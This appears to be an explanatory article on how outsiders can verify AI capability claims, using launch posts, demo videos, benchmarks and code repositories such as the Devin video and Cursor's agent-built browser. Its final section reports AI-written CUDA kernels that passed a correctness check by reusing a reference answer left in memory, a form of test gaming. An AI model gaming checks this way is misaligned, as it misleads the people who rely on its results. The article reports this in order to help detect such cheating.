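# Verifying AI capability claims through public demos, open code and published methods

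## Capability claims and what it takes to check them

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a task, or that it does so at a stated rate, cost or speed. Developers make these claims in launch posts, research papers and system cards, which are documents published with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Customers, investors and regulators act on the claims, but few of them can watch the developer run the tests, so they have to rely on whatever the developer releases with the claim. That may be a video, a demo anyone can try, code, the model itself, a table of scores, or a finished piece of work such as a mathematical proof. Any such release that others can inspect or run is called an artifact.

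How much a public demo, open code or a published method helps in checking a claim depends on the claim's exact wording, and one sentence in an announcement often contains several claims.

### The parts of one announcement

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

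To check this, a reader first has to know which checkpoint the developer tested. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The version a developer tests may differ from the one it sells. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, the paid interface that lets other people's programs send requests to a model. It warns that the output may differ slightly from the public version of ChatGPT's, because the instructions and tools around the model differ.

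OpenAI used only the "offline set" of OSWorld, the part that works without internet access. It reports a partial score, which gives credit for partly finished work, so readers can't tell from the 72.6% how many tasks Astra completed. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting (roughly, how long the model may think), and the times come from "latency simulations" that the post does not explain. OpenAI gives no margin of error or number of runs, so it is unclear how often Astra would do this well.

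The sentence also compares Astra with OpenAI's own older model, which Astra beats by 6.9 points. A table further down the page lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same test, 2.4 points behind Astra. The last part of the claim is the wider ability that OpenAI infers, which it states in the heading above the result: "The world's best computer use model".

OpenAI disclosed most of these qualifications in its tables and footnotes, but a reader who stops at the headline will miss nearly all of them.

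### Five kinds of claim

The easiest capability claims to check are that a system did something once. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. It published the proof, so anyone with the training can check it. One real success is enough to establish such a claim, even if later attempts fail. Checking is harder when the evidence has to stay private. By OpenAI's account, Astra also found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a security test. OpenAI is responsibly disclosing them to the software's maintainers, so everyone else has to wait to check the claim.

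A claim that a system succeeds at a given rate needs many trials, a count of the failures, and the number of attempts allowed per task. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. Both figures can be right, but someone who gets one attempt should expect the first. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Readers usually care about the second, which has a wider margin of error because the benchmark holds only a sample of that population.

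To show that one system beats another, a developer has to give both the same questions under the same conditions, and the lead has to exceed the error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on a software engineering test. The runner-up scored 45.3%, plus or minus 6.3, so the lead is larger than the two margins combined. The next three models scored between 40.8% and 41.5% with similar margins, which is too close to rank them reliably.

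Comparisons can also mislead when both numbers are correct. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which a new method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test against a baseline of 52.3. The baseline was run on an older version of the test, so the 5.8-point gain is meaningless. A reviewer who reran only the new method would get 58.1 and not notice the problem. In a real case, the Astra post reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for its predecessor on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, a sevenfold gap. According to a footnote, a cap on the number of turns limited the older model, which reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. That reduces the gap to about 3.4 times. The software around a model in a test, called the harness, can matter as much. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 62.7%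 and 99.9% on the same reasoning test with two different harnesses.

A process claim is about how a result was produced, such as without human help, in 88 hours, or at a given cost. The result alone cannot settle such a claim, since a proof can be correct whoever wrote it. A complete, dated log or an independent witness would settle it. With its prime-number proofs, OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, which gives some idea of how the model reached them but cannot rule out help in the parts OpenAI cut. Small process claims also appear in footnotes. For one coding test, OpenAI gave Astra a special instruction, printed it in full, and said it had not optimized the instruction for the test. An outsider can rerun the test with that wording but cannot tell from the release whether OpenAI tried other wordings first.

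### From a narrow test to a broad ability

Claims of general ability are the hardest to settle. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief, offer a three-step check. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which someone can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic), or a construct, which nobody can (intelligence). Next the reader writes the claim out in full. Only then does the reader turn to the evidence, with five questions:

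- Does the test cover all the relevant cases? (content validity)
- Does it agree with an established standard? (criterion validity)
- Does it measure the ability in question, or something else such as skill at taking tests? (construct validity)
- Would the result hold in other settings? (external validity)
- What happens when people use and interpret the score? (consequential validity)

Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. They find that a high score mostly supports the modest claim that the model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended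 questions. It gives very little support to the claim that the model reasons at graduate level in general. To support that claim, a developer would have to show that the test covers diverse kinds of reasoning, that its results agree with those of other reasoning tests, and that the model also succeeds outside science, for instance at logic puzzles or philosophy. Salaudeen and colleagues call these ratings subjective, and one could rate the claims a little differently, but a higher score does not change the ratings. Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the same questions, is very strong support for the modest claim but almost no support for the broadest one.

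OpenAI's inference went much further at the Astra launch, where co-founder Greg Brockman announced the "AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work, and relied on a collection of specialized tests instead. Dozens of narrow tests pointing the same way are evidence of a broad ability, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a proposal for research papers that machines can audit, asks for this sort of variety in test conditions before it accepts a claim to generality. But OpenAI picked the tests, and it omitted GDPval, the one closest to its own definition of AGI.

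### Reproduction and replication

If a developer releases everything behind a reported score, an outsider can try to reproduce or replicate it. Reproduction means getting the same result with the developer's own code, weights and test questions. Replication means getting it with a new implementation that the outsider builds from the published description.

A successful reproduction shows that the code produces the reported number. But if a bug in the code marks wrong answers as right, everyone who runs it will get the same inflated score. Replication would probably expose the bug, because a second team writing its own code is unlikely to make the same mistake. A failed replication is hard to interpret, though, because the claim may be false or the developer may have left some detail out of the description.

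Reproducing a result on the same machine is easy to mistake for external replication. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), the researchers reran their work on their own machine and put their code, inputs and recorded outputs in a public archive. They caution that this "does not turn same-host reproduction into external replication".

Reproduction is also a matter of degree. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and its grading scheme includes a grade for runs that fall just short of the reported number. Lower grades go to runs that exhaust their resources before producing a valid number, and to code that fails before the experiment starts. A run that stops because it lacks computing power is not evidence against the paper. Attempts to reproduce the largest models usually face this limit, since hardly anyone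 outside the big laboratories could afford to retrain one.

### The steps of access

What an outsider can attempt depends on how much the developer hands over.

| The developer releases | An outsider can now | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A press statement | Compare it with what is already public | Whether any test took place |
| A video | See one run | How many runs failed, and what the editor cut |
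| A hosted demo (the public queries a system on the developer's computers) | Try new questions | Which version is answering |
| A paid interface | Run thousands of questions and measure a rate | Whether the version stays the same |
| Weights | Run one fixed version indefinitely and study its insides | How the developer trained and tested it |
| Code | Rerun the developer's procedure and look for errors | What the model learned from |
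| Training data | Search it for test questions, whose presence (contamination) inflates scores | Whether the developer left anything out |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes a similar six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. It is still used, for instance in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The lower rows of the table are not strictly cumulative, though. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) points out that someone with access to the training data does not necessarily have the source code. Developers often release only the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) classes such models as downloadable and reserves "fully open" for those whose code, weights, training data and documentation are all public.

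Testers sometimes need more than paid access to a model to check a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes one such case from 2026. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt to Fable 5 for risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts, and testers could find the substitution only by searching a separate log. Through the API, Fable 5 refused flagged prompts unless the tester chose to let Opus 4.8 answer them. The testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond both ways and got 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged prompts and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. A customer might experience either level of performance, but neither score is a clean measurement of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the private questions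 for 30 days.

This kind of access can also disappear. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for every user after a US export-control directive. Nobody outside the company could repeat a test until it restored the service. A developer can't shut off weights that people have already downloaded.

Developers have reasons for stopping partway down the table. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) list trade secrets, privacy and security as the common ones, but add that limited access makes it easier for a developer to misrepresent how well a system performs. Both points can apply to the same release. For example, Anthropic's filters were meant to prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse, but they also interfered with measurement.

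### What makes a claim verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. The OSWorld score meets this definition, but OpenAI's slogan for Astra, "A new generation of intelligence", does not, because no result would count against it. The definition does not require the certainty of a mathematical proof, and a false claim can be verifiable, since someone may be able to show that it is false. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, uses the term only for statements that a verification mechanism has already substantiated, so the OSWorld score would not count until somebody had checked it. The broader definition is more useful for judging an announcement on the day it appears.

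Brundage and colleagues sort the ways to check claims into three groups. Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and what outsiders can see. They include third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which people look for ways to misuse a system), bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. Software mechanisms give evidence about a particular system. They include audit trails that record how a developer built and deployed it, interpretability research into its inner workings, and machine-learning methods that protect private data. Hardware mechanisms include secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project used, and computing resources for academics.

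Brundage and colleagues wrote mainly about safety, security, fairness and privacy, but much of what they say also applies to capability. A claim about process needs something like an audit trail. Precise measurement of computing power would help check a claim about cost, and academics without computing power of their own cannot reproduce much. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

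### Two audits of published claims

Two audits from 2026 measured how far published claims fall short. In one, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. The audit covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, each rated on a six-field rubric. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the developer's test setting.

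All three are easy to find in current launch posts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, says the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences" but doesn't define the bar. In the table below that line, several scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to a different model, Mythos 5.2, and on one cybersecurity test the laboratories' scores come from different tasks. In OpenAI's tables for Astra, eight rows are labelled "internal", and outsiders cannot run those tests. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found the same problem in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where several of the strongest results depended on in-house test frameworks and proprietary methods.

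Chaudhury, the paper's sole author, calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% figure, about 13 of 61 claims, should be treated as preliminary. Even for a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 13% to 33%. Chaudhury does not state in the abstract how the claims were chosen or who rated them. Both could affect the result, since an auditor who picks bold headline claims will find fewer that check out, and two people can easily disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous.

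Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* covers a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards (another name for system cards, often much shorter) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

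Mahule repeatedly resampled the claims to get an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the main figure. The interval reflects chance variation in which claims were sampled, but not a biased choice of documents or a rater with unusual standards. Mahule, also a sole author, does not describe the document selection or the raters in the abstract. The HELM reports further complicate the result because outside testers write them, rather than the models' developers.

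The two audits measured different properties on different material, so the difference between 38.1% and 21% doesn't show that one group of developers is more honest or that things are improving. A claim can be well supported in a document and still be impossible for an outsider to check. Neither audit tested whether the claims were true.

Some of the failures probably come from the lack of a common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels. The US government has begun to work on shared rules for benchmark tests. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running and reporting them, and the accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent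 practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

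## Public demonstrations

People often see an AI system in a demonstration before they read its test results. The developer may publish an edited video, run the system live for an audience, or open a hosted demo to the public. These forms differ in who picks the inputs (the questions, images or tasks), who sees the system fail, and what record an outsider can keep.

| Form | Who chooses the inputs | Who sees the failures | What an outsider can record |
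|---|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The developer | The developer | The finished cut |
| Live event | Usually the developer, sometimes the audience | The audience sees those on stage, and only the developer sees those in rehearsal | Everything on stage |
| Hosted demo | Anyone | Users see their own, and the developer can see all of them | One's own questions and answers, with the time |

A live demonstration rules out the editing that is possible in a video, but the developer may still have rehearsed the task many times or be playing back a stored answer. Letting the audience choose the task on the spot addresses both problems, but a person could still be secretly helping the system. In a robot demonstration, for example, someone in another room could be steering the machine without the audience being able to tell.

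### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds at some task 5% of the time, and its developer films 45 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^45, or about 10%. The chance of at least one success to publish is therefore

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90.

At a success rate of 1%, the developer would need about 230 attempts for the same 90% chance. For a quick software task, a few machines could run that many attempts in one night.

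A viewer learns almost nothing about a system's reliability from a successful clip chosen from many attempts. A system that never fails is certain to yield a publishable clip, and one that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 90% chance of yielding at least one across all the attempts. The perfect system is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a clip. If the developer had promised in advance to publish the first attempt, whatever happened, the perfect system would be 20 times as likely to produce a successful clip, even though that clip could look exactly the same as the chosen one.

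Splicing takes together makes a demo video even weaker evidence of reliability. If a system gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes an unbroken run about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10). A developer who can restart from the last good step and splice the takes together needs two tries per step on average, or about twenty step attempts for the whole video.

A long run of live successes is better evidence, though weaker than it seems. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty live trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 10%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. The approximation is too rough for very small n, but the exact formula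 shows that five flawless tasks at a launch event are compatible with a system that fails 45% of the time.

The rule also applies only if the trials resemble what users will ask for. Thirty runs without a failure on rehearsed inputs give no upper bound on the failure rate for other inputs.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google promoted Gemini, its new AI model, with a video called "Hands on with Gemini". According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video had 1.6 million views and showed an AI that appeared to respond in real time to speech and video. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. It later confirmed to the BBC that Gemini had responded to still frames and typed prompts, not live video or speech.

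*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a companion blog post by a creative director at Google, disclosed this on the first day by printing the images and prompts for several of the tricks. Shown a photo of a fist on its own, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It identified rock, paper, scissors only after Chen put three photos together and typed "Hint: it's a game." For a ball-and-cup trick, Chen first typed out the starting positions and two worked examples, each giving the swap and where the ball ended up. Gemini then gave the correct answer for a third swap. Chen added that it didn't always do so, and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

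Google defended the video. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, called it "completely real" at a Fortune conference (Fortune, 2023). She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts. Oriol Vinyals, another vice president, said much the same in a post on X, which Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* quotes. He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like".

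Even if all the outputs are genuine, the video can still be misleading because viewers misunderstood the inputs. Chen's prompts support the claim that Gemini could name a game from three photos and a hint. Viewers came away believing that it could follow a moving scene and a spoken conversation, but neither the video nor the blog post has any evidence for that. Chen's post is better evidence than the video because readers could copy the prompts, change the order of the cups and see what happened once Google opened the model to the public.

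### The Devin freelance job

Cognition, a start-up, launched a coding assistant called Devin in March 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing site, and that Devin could do them. A video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer-vision model, then compiling a report. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Cognition also claimed that Devin could "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks".

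About a month later Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the footage in detail. He could read the client's job post, file names and the times of Devin's messages on screen, and the code repository the client wanted to use was public.

The client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* explains that Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the client's post, which didn't include that request, and told it to "figure it out". Devin never produced the instructions. The video also showed Devin finding and fixing a bug, but the bug was in a file that Devin had created, not one from the client's repository. Brown did the requested job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent about six hours on its version. Another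 engineer spotted the words "road damage" in the site's search box, which suggests that Cognition had searched for a suitable job.

Devin was claimed to be able to do the jobs clients post, but it did not do the job shown in its promotional video. It did complete a task of some kind with little help, which was unusual in early 2024, and 80 Level concedes that picking a good example for such a video is normal.

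Wu did not say how many Upwork jobs Devin had attempted. The launch post does include a success rate, below the videos, for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 1.96%. It failed on about six issues out of seven.

Independent users later got a similar figure. In January 2025, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* on 20 tasks that their team at the research lab Answer.AI had given Devin. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and 3 were inconclusive. The success rate was therefore 15%, though with so few tasks a standard 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The tasks were quite different from those in SWE-bench, so the close match is partly luck. Still, someone who read the score instead of watching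 the videos would have had a fair idea of what to expect. At a 15% success rate, someone who makes 15 attempts has a 91% chance of getting at least one success to film.

Husain and colleagues would have reported a perfect record if they had stopped after their first two tasks. Devin completed both, and one of them, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, took about an hour and only a few minutes of human attention. Devin succeeded at one of the next 18 tasks, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. In one case Devin seemed to have built a custom color theme for a web page, which would have passed for a success on video, but the team noticed that the colors came from the default theme and Devin's code was doing nothing.

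These results are now out of date. In a 2025 review republished by its partner WWT, Cognition says that engineers' acceptance rate for Devin's code changes has doubled. Devin has also been able to run on GPT-6 Astra since September 2026.

### Galactica's three days

Meta took a bigger risk with Galactica, a language model for science, by letting the public choose the inputs from the first day. When the hosted demo opened on November 15, 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that from a typed prompt it would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Three days later, he tweeted that the demo was offline and that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) quotes both tweets.

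Scientists asked Galactica about subjects they knew. Vice reported that Michael Black, who directs an institute for intelligent systems, collected examples of text that sounded authoritative but was wrong. Some citations named real researchers but pointed to nonexistent papers and code repositories. Another researcher, Willie Agnew, found that queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

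According to The Decoder's *Danger to science*, LeCun objected that Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car. His objection is a reasonable defense of releasing an imperfect system, but not of the tweet, which promised relevant references without qualification, so a few invented ones were enough to refute it.

The examples could not show how often Galactica went wrong, because critics can select examples just as developers can. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 90% chance of making at least one mistake in 45 queries, and a public demo gets far more queries than that. People share the worst answers. Only Meta could count all the answers, good and bad.

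The team behind the demo said that researchers who wanted to reproduce the results could still access the models after the demo was taken down, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). But most of the people who had found the problems had used the web page, and few of them would have set up a large model themselves.

### What runs behind the page

Of the three forms, only a hosted demo allows outsiders to collect a proper sample of answers. A tester can write 300 new questions, record every answer and report the failure rate. But the result applies only to whatever was answering at the time, and the tester usually can't tell what that was.

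The developer can change the model behind a public demo without telling anyone. A tester who later gets a different answer won't know whether the model has changed or its answers vary between runs, and earlier transcripts may come from a version that nobody can query any more. Recording the date and exact wording of each question helps, because someone can then rerun the whole set and compare success rates.

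There may also be more than one system behind the page. Agnew's blank results probably came from a filter, so they revealed little about what Galactica itself would have written. Anthropic's filters passed some questions meant for Fable 5 to an older model. A developer could even use a competitor's model. Testers came to suspect this of the hosted interface for Reflection 70B in 2024. Outsiders can use some statistical tests to check for a swapped model, but casual visitors won't run them.

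Testers without access to a model's weights must rely on small clues. The programmer Simon Willison compares new models by asking each to draw a pelican on a bicycle. In tests of several OpenAI models in 2026, Willison noticed that the prompt came to 16 tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) for GPT-6 Astra and Luna, but 26 for Sol and Terra. Willison wondered whether Astra and Luna were more closely related than OpenAI had disclosed. The guess is sensible, but the count mainly reflects how a system splits text and any hidden text added to the prompt, and unrelated models can split text the same way.

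### Who gets to try it first

Developers often let a few chosen people use a system before everyone else, which adds another form of selection. In a recent example, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model would go first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's launch page showed outputs that the company had picked, from fields such as game development and electrical engineering, along with praise from business partners.

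People still formed opinions immediately. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, based a first assessment on official information and early testers' testimonials, and said the model's one big problem was that it was "too good". According to Creative Bloq, within two days a user on X was predicting that anyone could soon give an AI a clip and a screenshot of a game and get back a near-identical clone.

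Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, objected on launch day that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, called this good marketing that often turns out to be misleading, and expected the early excitement to fade as it had with other models. He found Astra "pretty impressive" and perhaps a genuine advance, but thought it was still unclear how robust its abilities were, which hand-picked successes can't settle.

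Early testers who post only their best results can make an unreliable system look reliable. Suppose 40 testers each try a difficult task 45 times. If the system succeeds on 5% of attempts, about 36 of them will have a success to post, and the public will see what looks like 36 independent confirmations that the system works. Inviting people who already like the company's products makes this bias worse, since they are less likely to look for failures, and some may worry that reporting failures would lose them early access next time.

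However, some of the earliest testers of Astra measured it rather than praising it. Willison (2026) had no access on launch day but could already quote the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had Astra level with OpenAI's previous model on its general index and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Developers may also have practical reasons to limit access at first. Wu said that Cognition was limiting access to Devin while it added capacity.

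The length of the restricted period probably matters more than who is invited. For Astra, OpenAI promised wider access within days. Only a select group had access to Devin at first. Husain and colleagues recall that this group posted "breathless tweets", while detailed accounts from actual users were hard to find. They published their own account ten months after the launch.

### What a demonstration can prove

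One genuine success is enough when the claim is only that a system did something once. The first machine to do something people thought impossible is impressive even without a success rate. In security, the rate may not matter, because an attacker who can try 45 times needs only one success.

For a demonstration to support a capability claim, viewers need to see the complete input, be able to check the output, and have some assurance that no person intervened. The Gemini video did not show the complete input. The Devin video left out part of the client's request, which Brown could establish only because the original post was visible in the frame.

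Demonstrations also reach people who will never run code or read a system card, and some of those people are the best judges available. A biologist can recognize an invented biology citation faster than most programmers can. Anyone can see that a pelican has both legs on the same side of a bicycle, a mistake Willison found Astra still made at all but its highest setting. Striking demos also attract testers. Brown examined the Devin video closely because so many people had believed it, and Answer.AI spent a month with the product because the early demos looked so good.

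## Code repositories

When a developer releases code with a claim, outsiders can run the program, read how it works and look for mistakes instead of relying on outputs the developer picked. The code usually sits in a repository, a folder that keeps the past versions of its files. Each saved change, called a commit, has an author, a date and an identifier computed from its contents, so two people who use the same identifier are looking at the same code.

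An outsider first has to find the commit behind the claim, since the code may have changed between the test and the announcement. The outsider then builds the program, turning the source code into something a computer can run. Many repositories also run automatic tests on every change (continuous integration), and anyone can see whether they passed. The history gives an idea of who wrote the code and when, and the list of dependencies (outside libraries the program uses) helps show how much of the work other people had already done. The outsider can then rerun the measurement the developer reported.

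Developers can make their results much easier to reproduce. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, comes with a file listing the command that reproduces each headline claim, along with one row of data per run. The researchers left out the full record of the runs, 43 GB of logs and system files, so readers can recompute the numbers but can't retrace everything the agents did.

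### Cursor's browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published a post about running hundreds of AI agents on one project. It had asked them to build a web browser from scratch, and reported that they wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. The post linked to the repository, FastRender. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post drew over 6 million views.

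Two days after the announcement, a developer known as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Changes had gone into the main version even though recent automated tests were failing. Cursor hadn't named the commit that produced its screenshots, so outsiders had no quick way to find a working version, if there was one.

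Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, replied on Hacker News that the system running the agents "can occasionally leave the repo in an incomplete state". He had already merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Build instructions were also added, and in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following them on a Mac and getting a working browser window. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's blog legibly and mostly correctly, though a huge plus icon appeared near Google's search button.

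In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin showed the FastRender browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, a little slowly. One of the agents had disabled JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because the engine that runs it wasn't finished.

Lin also told Willison that the broken commits were a deliberate trade for speed. About 2,000 agents were working at the peak, and requiring every commit to compile could have left them waiting for one another. They were therefore allowed to introduce small errors, which usually disappeared after a few more commits. Lin described the result as "a stable rate of errors". This is compatible with what embedding-shapes found, because if agents introduce errors as fast as they fix them, every commit can be broken even though each error is soon fixed. The project also had nearly 30,000 commits in about three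 weeks, so at the average rate 100 commits took less than two hours.

Still, the explanation doesn't help someone who wanted to check the announcement on the day it appeared. Cursor could have let the agents run until a version compiled and then linked to that version. Willison ran a later version of the browser, and a commenter asked Lin what he had done to it after people failed to compile the original. If a person made the repairs, the week without human help did not by itself produce the working browser.

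The dispute over "from scratch" was about FastRender's dependencies. Some readers saw parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, in the dependency list and concluded that the agents had merely combined other people's work. Another commenter pointed out that a project may make little use of a library it lists. According to this commenter, FastRender used Servo's parts for breaking up HTML, matching style rules and some low-level structures, and a library called Taffy for two kinds of page layout, while the agents wrote most of the rest. Willison thought the obvious display errors showed that the agents had not wrapped an existing engine.

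Lin said the agents had chosen almost all the libraries themselves and he had never told them how much to write on their own. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so that it wouldn't have to wait for the agents building a new one. Lin accepted that the agents could have written some of these components and began removing them.

"From scratch" was therefore too strong, and the version Cursor linked to did not work. But the code leaves little doubt that AI agents can write most of a program that displays real web pages, which Willison had predicted for 2029. The code doesn't show that the program is well designed. A Hacker News user, polyglotfacto, read the part that updates the page and found that it left out a step required by the web standard, a mistake that someone looking at a screenshot would probably miss.

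No one can tell for certain from the repository whether the agents worked for a week without help. The dates and author names on commits are some evidence, but whoever makes a commit can set both to anything. An outsider also can't easily repeat the experiment, which used trillions of tokens by Cursor's count.

The critic then tried a much smaller version of the browser project. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (embedding-shape, 2026), posted on Hacker News, set a three-day limit and allowed no outside Rust libraries beyond what the operating system provides. Both browsers are written in Rust. A single agent wrote about 20,000 lines. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, opened his blog in the new browser and found everything in the right place except for a missing image. He had assumed that such a project needed elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines of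 code.

The small browser shows that a basic page renderer needs less code than Cursor's agents wrote, so the size of FastRender's code is poor evidence of how much they achieved. It does not test Cursor's more interesting claim, about how long agents can work alone, because embedding-shapes directed the agent throughout. Lin said that once FastRender's agents had started, he could only stop them.

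### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

FastRender was released without a measurement that others could rerun. In February 2025, by contrast, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI released more than 17,000 measured kernels with its AI CUDA Engineer, the system that wrote them. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. Sakana compared each kernel with the same operation in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. It said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

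A kernel counted only if it gave the same answer as PyTorch. The test ran PyTorch's version first, which left the correct answer in the chip's memory. When the kernel then allocated memory for its own answer, it could get the same block, with PyTorch's answer still in it. A kernel that wrote nothing there would pass, and it would run very fast because it skipped the work. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, lists this among the common ways that AI-written kernels cheat.

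A user on X exposed the flaw by running the two versions in the opposite order. When the kernel ran first, it had no PyTorch answer in memory to reuse, and it failed the check. Outsiders also timed one kernel for which Sakana had claimed a 150-fold speedup and found it about three times slower than PyTorch.

Sakana already knew about this sort of cheating. According to Halfacree, it had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run, but it evidently missed some cases. The Stanford lab warns that models keep finding new exploits after developers fix the known ones, and recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand.

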